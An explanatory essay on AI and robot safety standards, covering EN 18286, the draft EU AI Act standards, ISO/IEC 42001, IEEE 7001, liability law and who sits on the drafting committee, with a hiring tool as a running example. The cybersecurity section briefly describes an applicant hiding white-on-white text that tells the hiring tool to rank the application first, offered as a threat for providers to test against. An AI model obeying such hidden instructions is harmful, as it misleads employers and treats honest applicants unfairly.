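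Fixed tests also have weaknesses. If every shuttle had to brake for the same dummy on the same track, a company could train its network on pictures of that dummy. The shuttle would pass, but the result would be weak evidence that it would brake for a child in a raincoat. A safety case at least requires the company to explain why its tests represent the street. That is a good reason to require both fixed tests and safety cases. Consumer Reports similarly argues that a safety case shouldn't excuse a manufacturer from meeting the existing vehicle standards.

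Monitoring after release is the strongest reply because the company can't write the results in advance, but it can still choose the threshold. If the shuttle company sees 14 late detections in 50,000 encounters and then changes its claim to one in 3,000, the same logs support the new claim. An authority could prevent this by making the company register its claims and thresholds before the first shuttle carries passengers, and by reviewing any later change as it would a change to the brakes.

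## What do standards for AI developers require, and what do they leave open?

Most standards for AI developers let a company choose its own limits, just as the shuttle company could choose its own threshold for late detections. The standards specify how the company must set those limits, test against them and keep records.

One reason the European AI standards set requirements for developers' activities is the range of products they cover. A committee that writes about robot arms can set limits in newtons, because the force of an arm hitting someone can be measured. The committee behind the AI standards has to cover software that screens job applications, software that helps run power grids and software that police use. These products can harm people's rights as well as their bodies, and no single unit measures both kinds of harm. But every developer can appoint someone responsible, assess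 risks, test before release and investigate complaints, so the committee can require those activities.

For machinery, more specific standards set numbers that ISO 12100 leaves open, such as how far a light curtain must be from the hazard. AI has few such standards, and none limits how many suitable applicants a hiring tool may wrongly reject.

European law also tends to set requirements for organisations. The AI Act puts most of its duties on providers, meaning companies that develop an AI system, or have one developed, and supply it under their own name. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include hiring tools. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, says that providers of these systems will ensure compliance partly through a quality management system.

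### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificate

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the first international management system standard for AI, in December 2023. Any organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI can apply it. It has the same structure as ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, so a company that already follows one of those can reuse many of its procedures.

A company that sells a hiring tool would start with an AI policy, approved by its top management, and a list of who is responsible for what. It would then assess its risks, such as losing a large customer, using its own criteria for which ones are acceptable. A separate impact assessment would cover the consequences for individuals and society, such as an applicant who is rejected because the tool misread a foreign degree.

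Next, the company chooses controls, measures for reducing the risks. An annex lists 38 of them, on subjects such as data quality, documentation and suppliers. The company doesn't have to use them all, but it must record which ones it uses and justify leaving out the rest. Internal auditors check whether staff follow the rules, managers review the results, and the company corrects what went wrong.

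A certificate usually lasts three years after the first outside audit, with a shorter audit each year. The certifiers have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, lists it as published.

Like other management system certificates, this one covers the organisation, not its products, and it may apply to only one office or product line. Suppose the company's rules require a quarterly report on how the hiring tool treats women and men. The auditor can confirm that four reports exist and that managers discussed them. A customer would learn more from the reports than from the certificate, because the company could keep its certificate even if all four reports showed that the tool rejects suitable women more often than suitable men and the managers recorded each time that the risk met their criteria.

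### The first European standard for the AI Act

In July 2026, CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286, on quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes it as the first standard supporting the AI Act.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that, to save time, an AI standard can skip the formal vote if national bodies approve it at the enquiry stage. The committee then deals with their comments in the next edition. But the national bodies didn't approve EN 18286 at that stage. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft fell short on both the number of countries in favour and the vote weighted by population. The draft also drew 1,288 comments, so the published text probably differs in places from the version that countries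 voted on.

That draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), defines quality as meeting the regulatory requirements. It notes that ISO 9001 also counts customers' expectations. Under the draft's definition, a hiring tool that satisfies recruiters is therefore of poor quality if it doesn't meet those requirements. The table shows the main parts of the quality management system.

| Part | What the draft requires of the provider |
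|---|---|
| Strategy | Identify the legal requirements for each AI system and document how it will meet them |
| Management | Adopt a quality policy, and make a specific role accountable for approving risk controls |
| Staff | Determine what skills the work needs and keep evidence that staff have them |
| Design | Define the intended purpose and turn legal requirements into verifiable system requirements |
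| Testing | Write test plans with numerical limits or other verifiable criteria for passing |
| Data | Set procedures for collecting, labelling, storing and deleting data |
| Suppliers | Choose suppliers by documented criteria and monitor them |
| Changes | Review the effects of planned and unintended changes |
| After release | Monitor each system until nobody uses it, and report serious incidents |
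| Review | Review the whole system at planned intervals, and after any incident that exposes a weakness in it |

The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are almost the only fixed numbers in the draft. The provider has two days if the incident involves critical infrastructure, ten if someone has died and fifteen in other cases.

Some of the text is only advice. The provider "should consider" consulting people whose rights the system may affect. In an example beneath this sentence, consulting workers is "essential" when developing a recruitment system. But an example can't create a requirement, so a provider could skip the consultation and still conform. An internal channel for staff to report concerns is also optional.

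### How it differs from ISO/IEC 42001

The draft includes a table matching its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, and it adapts several passages from that standard. The standards expert Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that Europe still wrote its own text because the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 didn't fully match the final Act.

One difference is that, according to Smith, a standard supporting the Act can't let providers make arbitrary decisions, such as selecting controls from a list. Under EN 18286, a provider can't drop data management because it considers the subject unimportant. But the draft lets the provider choose the numerical limits for its tests, and those limits may matter more to a job applicant than the list of procedures.

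The European draft is also tied more closely to individual products than ISO/IEC 42001, which starts from the organisation and its objectives. The draft requires technical documentation, instructions for use and monitoring for every AI system it covers, and the provider must be able to trace each version to the companies that received it. An auditor can therefore follow one hiring tool from its stated purpose to its test results.

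EN 18286 mainly serves Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The draft's table of legal requirements also lists one sentence of Article 11, on technical documentation, and Article 72, on monitoring after release, but not the articles on data, logging, transparency, human oversight or accuracy. The draft covers the risk management part of Article 17 only if the provider's risk management system complies with Article 9. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, an article on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es, reports that the Commission announced the standard's citation in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026, so a presumption of conformity now applies, but only to the duties the standard covers.

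### The drafts for the other duties

The committee is writing separate standards for the remaining articles. It still has some time because the Act, which the EU amended in 2026, will not take full effect until 2028 (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025).

The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, follows the same broad steps as ISO 12100 but covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) states that providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk but that the standard "does not specify acceptable risk levels". One provider of hiring tools could therefore accept a tool that wrongly rejects one suitable applicant in twenty, while another could accept one in five. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German public could comment on the draft until 11 November 2026.

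The committee first divided the draft on trustworthiness, prEN 18229, into two parts and now has four, covering logging, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. The logging part, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, went to enquiry in May 2026. It requires the system to record events automatically. The provider answers questions in a table to work out how much it must be able to trace. One question is whether any identified harm would be irreversible. If so, the provider must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it to the system.

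This resembles the decision tree in ISO 13849-1, and providers can still disagree about the answers. For example, a job applicant rejected by mistake can apply elsewhere, but may never get another chance at that job. If the provider treats that loss as irreversible, it has to keep its logs long enough for the applicant to discover the mistake.

The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, deals with five kinds of threat: corrupted training data, corrupted pre-trained models, inputs designed to mislead the system, theft of confidential information and flaws in the model. For each, it covers measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem. For example, an applicant might hide white text on a white page telling the hiring tool to rank the application first. The provider would have to consider this attack and test the tool against it.

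The draft's stated scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate, and the draft has a clause on acceptance criteria for tests. But if a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider can use another one and justify it. The result of a test also depends on how much the attacker knows. Someone who can try a thousand versions of an application on a copy of the tool will find weaknesses that an ordinary applicant won't. This is presumably why the draft also has a clause on assumptions about attackers' knowledge.

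The table compares the documents by how much they leave to the provider.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Threshold or metric |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management | Published | Fixed deadlines for incident reports; the provider sets the limits for tests |
| prEN 18228, risk management | Draft, after public comment | The provider sets the criteria for acceptable risk |
| prEN 18229-1, logging | Draft, sent to enquiry in May | A table links the provider's answers to specific duties |
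| prEN 18229-4, accuracy | Project begun in August | None yet |
| prEN 18281, computer vision | Draft, dated May | Describes metrics and how to apply them |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | Draft, sent to enquiry in May | Acceptance criteria for tests; the provider may justify other measures |

The other two parts of prEN 18229, on human oversight and transparency, are also unfinished. According to DIN, the German comment period on the human oversight part ended on 7 October, and the German draft of the transparency part is dated January 2027.

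The computer vision draft comes closest to specifying a metric. DIN says it covers quantitative metrics and includes requirements for implementing them. That would make results from two pedestrian detectors easier to compare, even without a pass mark. The draft doesn't help with a hiring tool that reads text, but ISO and IEC are preparing a separate standard for that, ISO/IEC 23282.

### From "appropriate" accuracy to a test

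Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The European Commission's *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022) listed accuracy among the subjects needing standards, but work on the accuracy part of prEN 18229 began only on 4 August 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Until that part is ready, a provider can use the process in EN 18286 but must choose the accuracy metric and limit itself.

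Under the draft of EN 18286, the provider of a tool that reads warehouse job applications and selects people for interview first defines this purpose. It then decides how to show that the tool complies with Article 15. Because the Official Journal has cited no standard on accuracy, the provider has to use another standard or its own method, justify it and supply objective evidence. It also has to state the accuracy requirement in a verifiable form.

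To test the tool, the provider could ask experienced recruiters to read 1,000 past applications without seeing the tool's choices. Suppose they judge 200 applicants suitable, 80 of them women and 120 men. The tool selects 190 people, of whom 150 are suitable. It wrongly rejects the other 50 suitable applicants and correctly rejects 760 unsuitable ones.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
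| Correct decisions overall | (150 + 760) / 1,000 | 91% |
| Selected applicants who are suitable | 150 / 190 | 79% |
| Suitable applicants whom the tool selects | 150 / 200 | 75% |
| The same for women | 52 / 80 | 65% |
| The same for men | 98 / 120 | 82% |

If the provider's test plan requires 90% correct decisions, the tool passes, although a tool that rejected everyone would be correct 80% of the time. If the plan requires the tool to select at least 80% of suitable applicants of each sex, the tool fails because it selects too few suitable women. Either plan would satisfy the draft's clause on testing, provided that the provider documents it, sets out the test conditions and fits it to the tool's purpose.

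The provider also has to decide how much data is enough. With 80 suitable women in the test, the 95% confidence interval around 65% runs from about 54% to 76%. Narrowing it to five points on either side would take about 350 suitable women. If one in five women who apply is suitable, the recruiters would have to read about 1,750 applications from women alone to find that many.

All these figures depend on the recruiters having judged correctly. A cheaper test would compare the tool's choices with the company's past hiring decisions. If managers used to favour men, a tool that did the same would get a high score.

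The provider must keep the test plan, the limits, the results and the conclusions, and update the technical documentation when the tool changes. Article 15 also requires the provider to state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. An employer could then see that the 91% covers all decisions and ask for the figures by sex.

After release, the provider has to monitor whether the tool still meets its objectives and define what counts as a breach, such as selecting fewer than 75% of suitable women over three months. This is hard to measure because employers interview only the people the tool selects and learn nothing about the suitable ones it rejects, just as the shuttle can't record people it never detects. To find out, a recruiter would have to read a random sample of rejected applications. Under the draft, a provider that can't do this itself must put the necessary monitoring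 requirements in the instructions for use.

An auditor can check all these records. The records also help an authority decide whether selecting 65% of suitable women is "appropriate", which remains a legal question.

### A standard with graded levels

IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, instead defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or other expert advisers. It covers robots and vehicles as well as systems without a body, such as medical diagnosis software. The table applies the levels for users to the hiring tool.

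| Level | What the user must get | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accessible information on how the system works, with examples | Check the handbook |
| 2 | Interactive training material | Have a new recruiter complete the training |
| 3 | On request, a brief explanation of what the system has just done | Ask why the tool rejected an applicant |
| 4 | On request, an explanation of what it would do in a given situation | Ask what would change if the applicant had a forklift licence |
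| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs | Compare the explanations for a new and an experienced recruiter |

These requirements apply to the product, so a tester can check them without auditing the company. A buyer can also put "level 3 for users" in a contract and compare competing tools.

IEEE 7001 defines levels of transparency but leaves whoever specifies the system to decide which level it needs, whereas ISO 13849-1 includes a method for finding the required performance level. It is also easier to test whether a system gives an explanation than whether the explanation is true. A tester can see within seconds that the tool gives a reason for rejecting an applicant. To find out whether it is the real reason, the tester could change the relevant detail and see whether the decision changes. If the tool cites a missing forklift licence but still rejects the same application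 with a licence added, the explanation was at best incomplete.

Transparency probably suits grading better than accuracy does. An explanation on request means much the same for a robot as for a hiring tool, but 95% accuracy might be excellent for predicting who will do a job well and terrible for detecting pedestrians.

### General-purpose models

A language model that can write code, summarise contracts and screen job applications has no single intended purpose, so the method used for the hiring tool has no obvious starting point. The AI Act sets separate duties for providers of these general-purpose models. The EN 18286 draft includes these providers in its definition of a provider, but the legal duties it covers are mainly those for high-risk systems.

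The standard can still affect them indirectly. If the hiring company builds its tool on another company's model, the draft requires it to keep the model under its own quality system and decide what checks the model needs. A small company may struggle to get the information it needs from a large supplier. It can test the finished tool itself, but it has to notice when the supplier changes the model.

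Few standards deal with such models directly. The cybersecurity draft has one clause on threats related to generative AI. Portail Qualité lists two ISO/IEC projects on generative AI, one on risks and one on output quality, but both are titled as guidance.

In Europe, a code of practice largely takes the place of standards. The European Commission has endorsed the code, according to its *General FAQ*, and companies can choose whether to sign. The chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models, which may pose "systemic" risks such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Companies that sign must define measurable risk tiers for these models and explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, but they set the criteria themselves, as in prEN 18228.

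Much of the code also concerns how a company is organised. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on one of the code's commitments, describes four responsibilities that a company must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The company must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. An assessor can check whether the company has named someone for each responsibility, but will find it harder to judge whether that person could delay the release of a profitable model. The report's detailed checklist for assigning the responsibilities should make this part of the code easier to assess.

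In the United States, the main reference is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It groups risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A 2024 supplement applies the framework to generative AI and lists twelve risks and about 200 suggested actions. Both documents are voluntary and neither sets requirements for conformance, so a company can truthfully say it uses the framework after adopting only a few of the suggestions.

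### The case for process requirements

Process requirements apply even to products that nobody had thought of when the committee wrote the standard. A provider of hiring tools and a provider of medical software can both follow EN 18286 without waiting for a committee to agree on a metric. Process requirements also go out of date slowly. A duty to investigate complaints is still useful after the technology changes, whereas a fixed accuracy limit that most tools cannot meet when the committee drafts it could be trivial to meet by the time it is published.

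They also cover failures that no test before release would reveal. If the hiring tool starts rejecting applicants from a new training college, a working complaints procedure might reveal the problem, which last year's accuracy test could not.

The main objection to these standards is that an unsafe product can meet them. The hiring company could require its tool to accept only 60% of suitable applicants, test it carefully, record a pass and review the result every year. It would have followed the testing procedure even if the tool rejected two in every five suitable applicants. Companies with the weakest products have the most reason to choose easy limits, so a buyer can't tell a good tool from a bad one by its certificate.

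Defenders can point out that documenting a limit makes the company's choice visible. An authority can ask why the company chose 60% and compare its answer with those of competitors. Without a documented limit, the company could run several tests and publish the best figure. The draft also requires the provider to review whether its requirements are adequate. But outside scrutiny depends on someone outside the company reading the documents. According to Smith, most providers of high-risk systems can assess their own conformance, so in many cases no outsider will have to read them before the product goes on sale.

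Process requirements may also make companies more careful in general, and studies of certified firms can test whether they do. For a particular product, the objection seems right, because a buyer learns little about how well the product works from a standard that lets the provider choose both the metric and the limit.

Standards committees could leave less to providers without agreeing on thresholds for every use. For example, a standard for hiring tools could specify how to choose the test applications and require every provider to report what share of the suitable applicants in each group its tool selects. Providers would still set their own thresholds, but one whose tool selected 65% of suitable women could no longer advertise only that the tool was 91% accurate.

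## What legal weight does conformance carry, and who decides what it requires?

The company that sells the hiring tool does not have to follow EN 18286, the European standard on quality management for AI providers. If it does, EU authorities must presume that it meets the legal duties the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. Experts from AI companies helped write the standard. In the United States and China, standards gain legal force in other ways. In a lawsuit after an accident, conformance often counts for less than a manufacturer might expect.

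### How a European standard gains legal effect

Since 1985, EU product laws have set broad "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. For example, the machinery law requires protective devices to be at an "adequate distance from the danger zone". Under ISO 13855, that distance is 928 mm for the casting cell.

A harmonised standard is a European standard that CEN, CENELEC or ETSI writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. The table shows how EN 18286 became a harmonised standard with legal effect.

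| Step | Who acts | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Essential requirements | European Parliament and Council | Article 17 of the AI Act (2024) requires a quality management system |
| Request | Commission | First request in May 2023, replaced in 2025 |
| Drafting | CEN and CENELEC | Adopted on 12 July 2026 |
| Review | Commission | Officials compare the text with the Act and the request |
| Citation | Commission | Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, in the Official Journal |
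| Presumption of conformity | National authorities and courts | Available since 14 October 2026 |

The last dates come from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. The Commission made its first request more than a year before the AI Act became law, so the committee began work while legislators were still changing the text its standards were meant to support.

The European Commission described its review of standards in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For AI standards it relies on its own staff, although it can also hire outside consultants. The reviewers use a checklist of criteria, including that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests should be reproducible. In February 2025, about a dozen officials applied the checklist to all the AI drafts and found problems with their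 level of detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together.

Another item on the checklist is that requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. EN 18286, as a quality management standard, can hardly meet that criterion, but the Commission cited it anyway, presumably because Article 17 itself imposes a duty on the company.

If a standard falls short, the Commission can refuse to cite it. The AI Act also allows the Commission to write its own technical rules, called "common specifications", which have the same legal effect as a cited standard. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

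### What the presumption covers

If an authority investigates the hiring tool in 2028, it has to presume that the company's quality management system meets Article 17, provided the company actually follows EN 18286. But that standard creates no presumption about accuracy. The company still has to show that selecting only 65% of suitable women is "appropriate", unless the Official Journal has cited an accuracy standard by then and the tool conforms to it.

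Even the presumption for Article 17 is slightly uncertain in law. The European Commission's 2025 request describes the presumption as applying to Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for AI systems, whereas Article 17 sets a duty for providers. But legislators referred to a presumption for both kinds of provision when they amended the Act in 2026, so a court would probably accept the presumption for Article 17.

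A provider can comply with the Act without using a harmonised standard, but it then needs its own evidence for every requirement. In a September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho wrote that following harmonised standards can in practice be the only way for companies to demonstrate compliance. A small company may well find it cheaper to buy the standard than to persuade an authority that another method is as good.

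The presumption makes an authority's job harder but doesn't give the company immunity. An authority can rebut it by showing that the company doesn't follow the standard, for example because its managers never held the reviews described in its records. It can also prove that the company's quality management system falls short of the Act even though it follows the standard. The Act also lets authorities demand changes to an AI system that fully complies but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

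A member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection to the standard itself. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's citation. In 2015, after an objection from Germany, the Commission restricted the citation of EN 474-1, a standard for earth-moving machinery. Manufacturers could still follow the clause on how well drivers can see around the machine, but doing so no longer gave them a presumption of conformity.

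### How late standards delayed the law

The presumption has little practical effect yet, because the duties it covers don't apply until December 2027. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed them. The regulation's text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Type of high-risk AI system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in listed areas, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
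| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation's preamble gives late standards as one of the main reasons. Without standards, companies would have had to work out for themselves what the Act required, at a higher cost. The standards committee wasn't the only cause, because common specifications, official guidance and the national enforcement authorities were late too. But the committee had missed its deadline of April 2025, set in the Commission's first request, by a long way.

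The Commission originally proposed that the duties start once it had confirmed that standards or other support were ready, or on the two new dates at the latest. A private committee's progress would then have helped to determine when a law took effect. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. Even so, some of the companies subject to the duties also supply experts to the committee, and the delay has given providers of hiring tools another sixteen months. Those companies had little reason to hurry, though the work is difficult enough to explain the delay without deliberate stalling.

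If the hiring tool goes on sale before 2 December 2027, the company can keep selling new copies, even years later, without meeting the new duties, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

### The law for robots

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces the machinery directive on 20 January 2027, also relies on essential requirements and harmonised standards. For most robot cells, the integrator checks its own work, signs a declaration of conformity and puts a CE mark on the cell. The robot arm usually comes with a declaration of incorporation instead, because it counts as incomplete under both the law and ISO 10218. A factory takes on the manufacturer's duties if it builds its own cell or substantially modifies a cell's hardware or software.

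The rules are stricter for some uses of machine learning. If a safety component has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and uses machine learning to perform a safety function, a notified body has to assess it instead of the manufacturer. Notified bodies are organisations that member states designate for such assessments. The camera that stops the casting robot when it detects a worker would need this assessment if it kept learning after installation. It is less clear whether the rule covers a network that stops learning before delivery.

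The 2026 regulation also moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Products in Section A have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk AI directly. Almost none of the Act applies to products in Section B, so the requirements have to come through the law for that type of product instead.

The Commission therefore has to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers that Parliament and the Council have given it. These acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy, as well as its rules on quality management, monitoring and incident reports, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, the designer of the camera has to meet the Machinery Regulation's general requirements for control systems and safety components,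 but not the additional AI requirements.

Standards for those additional requirements will probably take longer. Until the Official Journal cites standards written for machinery, a maker that follows the AI Act's harmonised standards will be presumed to conform with the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. At present this would help the camera maker with quality management but not with showing that the camera detects people, because the standards on accuracy and risk management aren't finished.

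The amendments also narrow the definition of a safety component. AI that only improves performance or convenience doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger someone. The camera clearly counts, because its purpose is to protect the worker. A network that plans the arm's path to save time is a harder case. If the light curtain and a separate speed limit still protect the worker when the plan is bad, the integrator can argue that the network's failure would endanger nobody.

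### The United States and China

American employers have to follow OSHA's workplace safety rules, but none of those rules is specific to robots. Congress gave the agency two years, starting in 1971, to turn existing consensus standards into regulations without the usual procedure, but the first American robot standard didn't appear until 1986.

OSHA relies on more general rules instead. Under one rule, a guard at the point where a machine does its work must conform to "any appropriate standards" or, if there are none, keep the operator's body out of the danger zone. Another, the general duty clause, requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

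To prove a violation of the general duty clause, OSHA must show that the hazard was recognised and that the employer had a feasible way to reduce it. The robot standard can help prove both. If the casting factory's light curtain is 320 mm too close, the standard is evidence that the industry knows about the hazard and has a way to calculate a safe distance. OSHA can therefore use a voluntary standard against an employer that never agreed to follow it. An employer that follows the standard has a good argument in its defence, but no formal presumption like the one in EU law.

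These rules apply to employers. Industrial robot makers don't need OSHA's approval before they sell their robots, so pressure to conform comes mostly from customers' contracts and the risk of lawsuits. For AI, some state laws give voluntary documents legal effect. For example, a 2025 Texas law offers a defence to companies that substantially comply with the generative AI supplement to NIST's risk framework and discover their own violation through an internal review.

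China's national standards are either mandatory or recommended. Mandatory standards cover matters such as health and safety, and companies may not make, import or sell a product that fails to meet them. Recommended standards are voluntary, but a company that publicly declares that its product follows one must ensure that it does. China has had a mandatory standard on labelling AI-generated content since September 2025, and the nine mandatory standards it plans for humanoid robots would have the same force.

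The difference matters most for unusual designs. Suppose a standard requires a humanoid to sit down when a person comes near, and a company invents a safer response. In the EU, the company could ignore the standard and prove to the authorities that its robot meets the essential requirements. If the standard were mandatory in China, the company couldn't sell the robot there until the government changed the standard. But a Chinese inspector wouldn't have to judge whether the company's alternative was as safe.

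### What conformance does in a liability claim

Suppose the arm injures the worker in the casting cell. In many countries, accident insurance pays the worker, who usually can't sue the employer. A lawsuit would therefore be against the robot maker or the integrator.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court presumes that it was defective.

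The manufacturer has no matching presumption in its favour. The court considers the legal safety requirements, but a product can meet them and still be less safe than people are entitled to expect. A manufacturer has a defence if compliance with the law caused the defect. That defence would rarely help the integrator of the casting cell, because harmonised standards are voluntary and the integrator could have put the curtain further away.

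The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property and data. It doesn't cover discrimination, so a woman whom the hiring tool wrongly rejected would have to use equality law. EN 18286 could help her indirectly because it requires the company to keep its test results, and a record of the gap between women and men would be useful evidence if she could obtain it.

American courts have long refused to treat common practice as proof of reasonable care. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats without working radios missed storm warnings and lost the barges they were towing. Few tugboat owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Most states let a manufacturer tell the jury that its product met industry standards, and the jury decides how much that matters.

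Pennsylvania is stricter. A man fell through the platform of a mobile scaffold and sued its maker, Werner. The trial judge refused to let the company show the jury that the scaffold met industry and government standards, and the state's supreme court upheld that decision in 2023. The court was applying strict liability, which depends on the product's condition and not on how careful its maker was.

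In *James Elliott* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice considered how a harmonised standard affects a private dispute. James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre in Dublin using crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. The rock contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the floors. The court ruled, among other things, that an Irish judge did not have to apply the presumption from EU construction law when deciding whether the rock was fit for sale. A presumption that lets a product onto the market therefore doesn't necessarily protect its seller from a customer's claim.

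### When a standard becomes part of the law

The better-known holding in *James Elliott* is that a harmonised standard is part of EU law because of the legal effects it has after citation, even though a private organisation writes it. The court also relied on the Commission's control over the process, including its "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies.

If standards are part of the law, people should be able to read them. But national standards bodies sell them, and the income helps pay for their work. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org from the US and Right to Know from Ireland, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned the refusal, finding an overriding public interest in access.

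The European Commission holds that this second ruling doesn't cover drafts, agendas or minutes, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. It argues that it must refuse requests for such documents because releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public interest could extend to drafting documents.

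By the Commission's own reasoning, EN 18286 has been part of EU law since October 2026, so anyone can ask the Commission for the text. But the public has no right to find out who wanted the draft to say that providers "should" rather than "shall" consider consulting the people their systems affect.

### Who sits on the committee

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about JTC 21, the committee that writes the AI standards. It wanted the Commission to ensure that experts' employers, consultants' clients and meeting minutes were made public, and that interests were better balanced. In a January 2025 report, the group had counted 55% of the committee's members as representatives of companies or consultancies, and 9% as civil society.

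The Commission replied with a different figure, taken from a questionnaire that a task group within the committee sent to members in March 2025. In the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The two counts differ less than they seem to, because each side finds that its own category is slightly more than half. The result may depend on whether an independent consultant with corporate clients counts as independent.

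Outsiders can't easily settle the question. Under the committee's code of conduct, participants may not reveal each other's identity or affiliation when they use information from meetings, and the questionnaire results are on a platform that requires a login. The Commission says the platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, not who employs them.

A headcount is also a poor measure of influence. Only national standards bodies vote on the finished text, which limits what a company can achieve by sending more people. But drafting takes years, and a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting. The EU funds four organisations to represent other interests in standards work. The trade union confederation ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year, and the consumer body ANEC receives €1.37 million. Those sums must cover all their standards work, not just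 AI.

These organisations still have some influence. A representative of small businesses leads the working group that produced EN 18286, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The environmental organisation ECOS seems mostly to follow the work without joining the technical discussions.

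Anyone else can comment during the public enquiry. This stage became more important in October 2025, when CEN and CENELEC decided to let AI standards skip the formal vote. The public can still comment as before, but national bodies lose their last chance to reject a standard, and responses to comments may have to wait years for the next edition.

### The industry's case and the Ombudsman's decision

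The Commission defends the role of industry on the grounds that turning a legal requirement into a technical one takes detailed knowledge of the products, and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. Corporate Europe Observatory proposed applying the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems, and therefore much of the expertise the committee needs.

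This is a good argument against banning companies, but a weaker one against naming them. A robot maker's engineer may be the best person to explain how an arm's stopping time changes with its load. If the public knew who employed the engineer, the committee would still have that knowledge, and readers could judge whether the proposed limit suited the employer's products. The Commission mainly replied that someone would first have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

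The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a summary of the decision, states that she found no maladministration. In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviewed their standards and was working to involve civil society more. But she stressed the importance of transparency and suggested several ways the Commission could encourage standards bodies to be more open.

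The decision clears the Commission of bad administration, but that doesn't establish that the committee is balanced. The Ombudsman has no power over CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations, and her suggestions to the Commission aren't binding. The Commission can observe meetings, and had seven officials registered to do so in February 2026, but they can't vote and don't take part in drafting.

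### Are committees making political choices?

Critics argue that legislators have handed value judgements to technical committees. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius made this argument about the first draft of the AI Act in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), suggesting that the real rule-making would happen in standards bodies. In her opening letter, the European Ombudsman also wrote that the committee's task involved "broader discretionary choices" about the right level of safety and protection of fundamental rights, as well as technical questions.

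Robot standards have always involved such choices. A committee needed measurements of pain to set the limits for contact force at a level where three-quarters of people already feel some pain, but no measurement could settle how much pain a worker should have to accept. Robot makers know more than anyone about how their machines move, but this gives them no special authority to decide how much pain is acceptable, and workers have at least as good a claim to be heard on that question.

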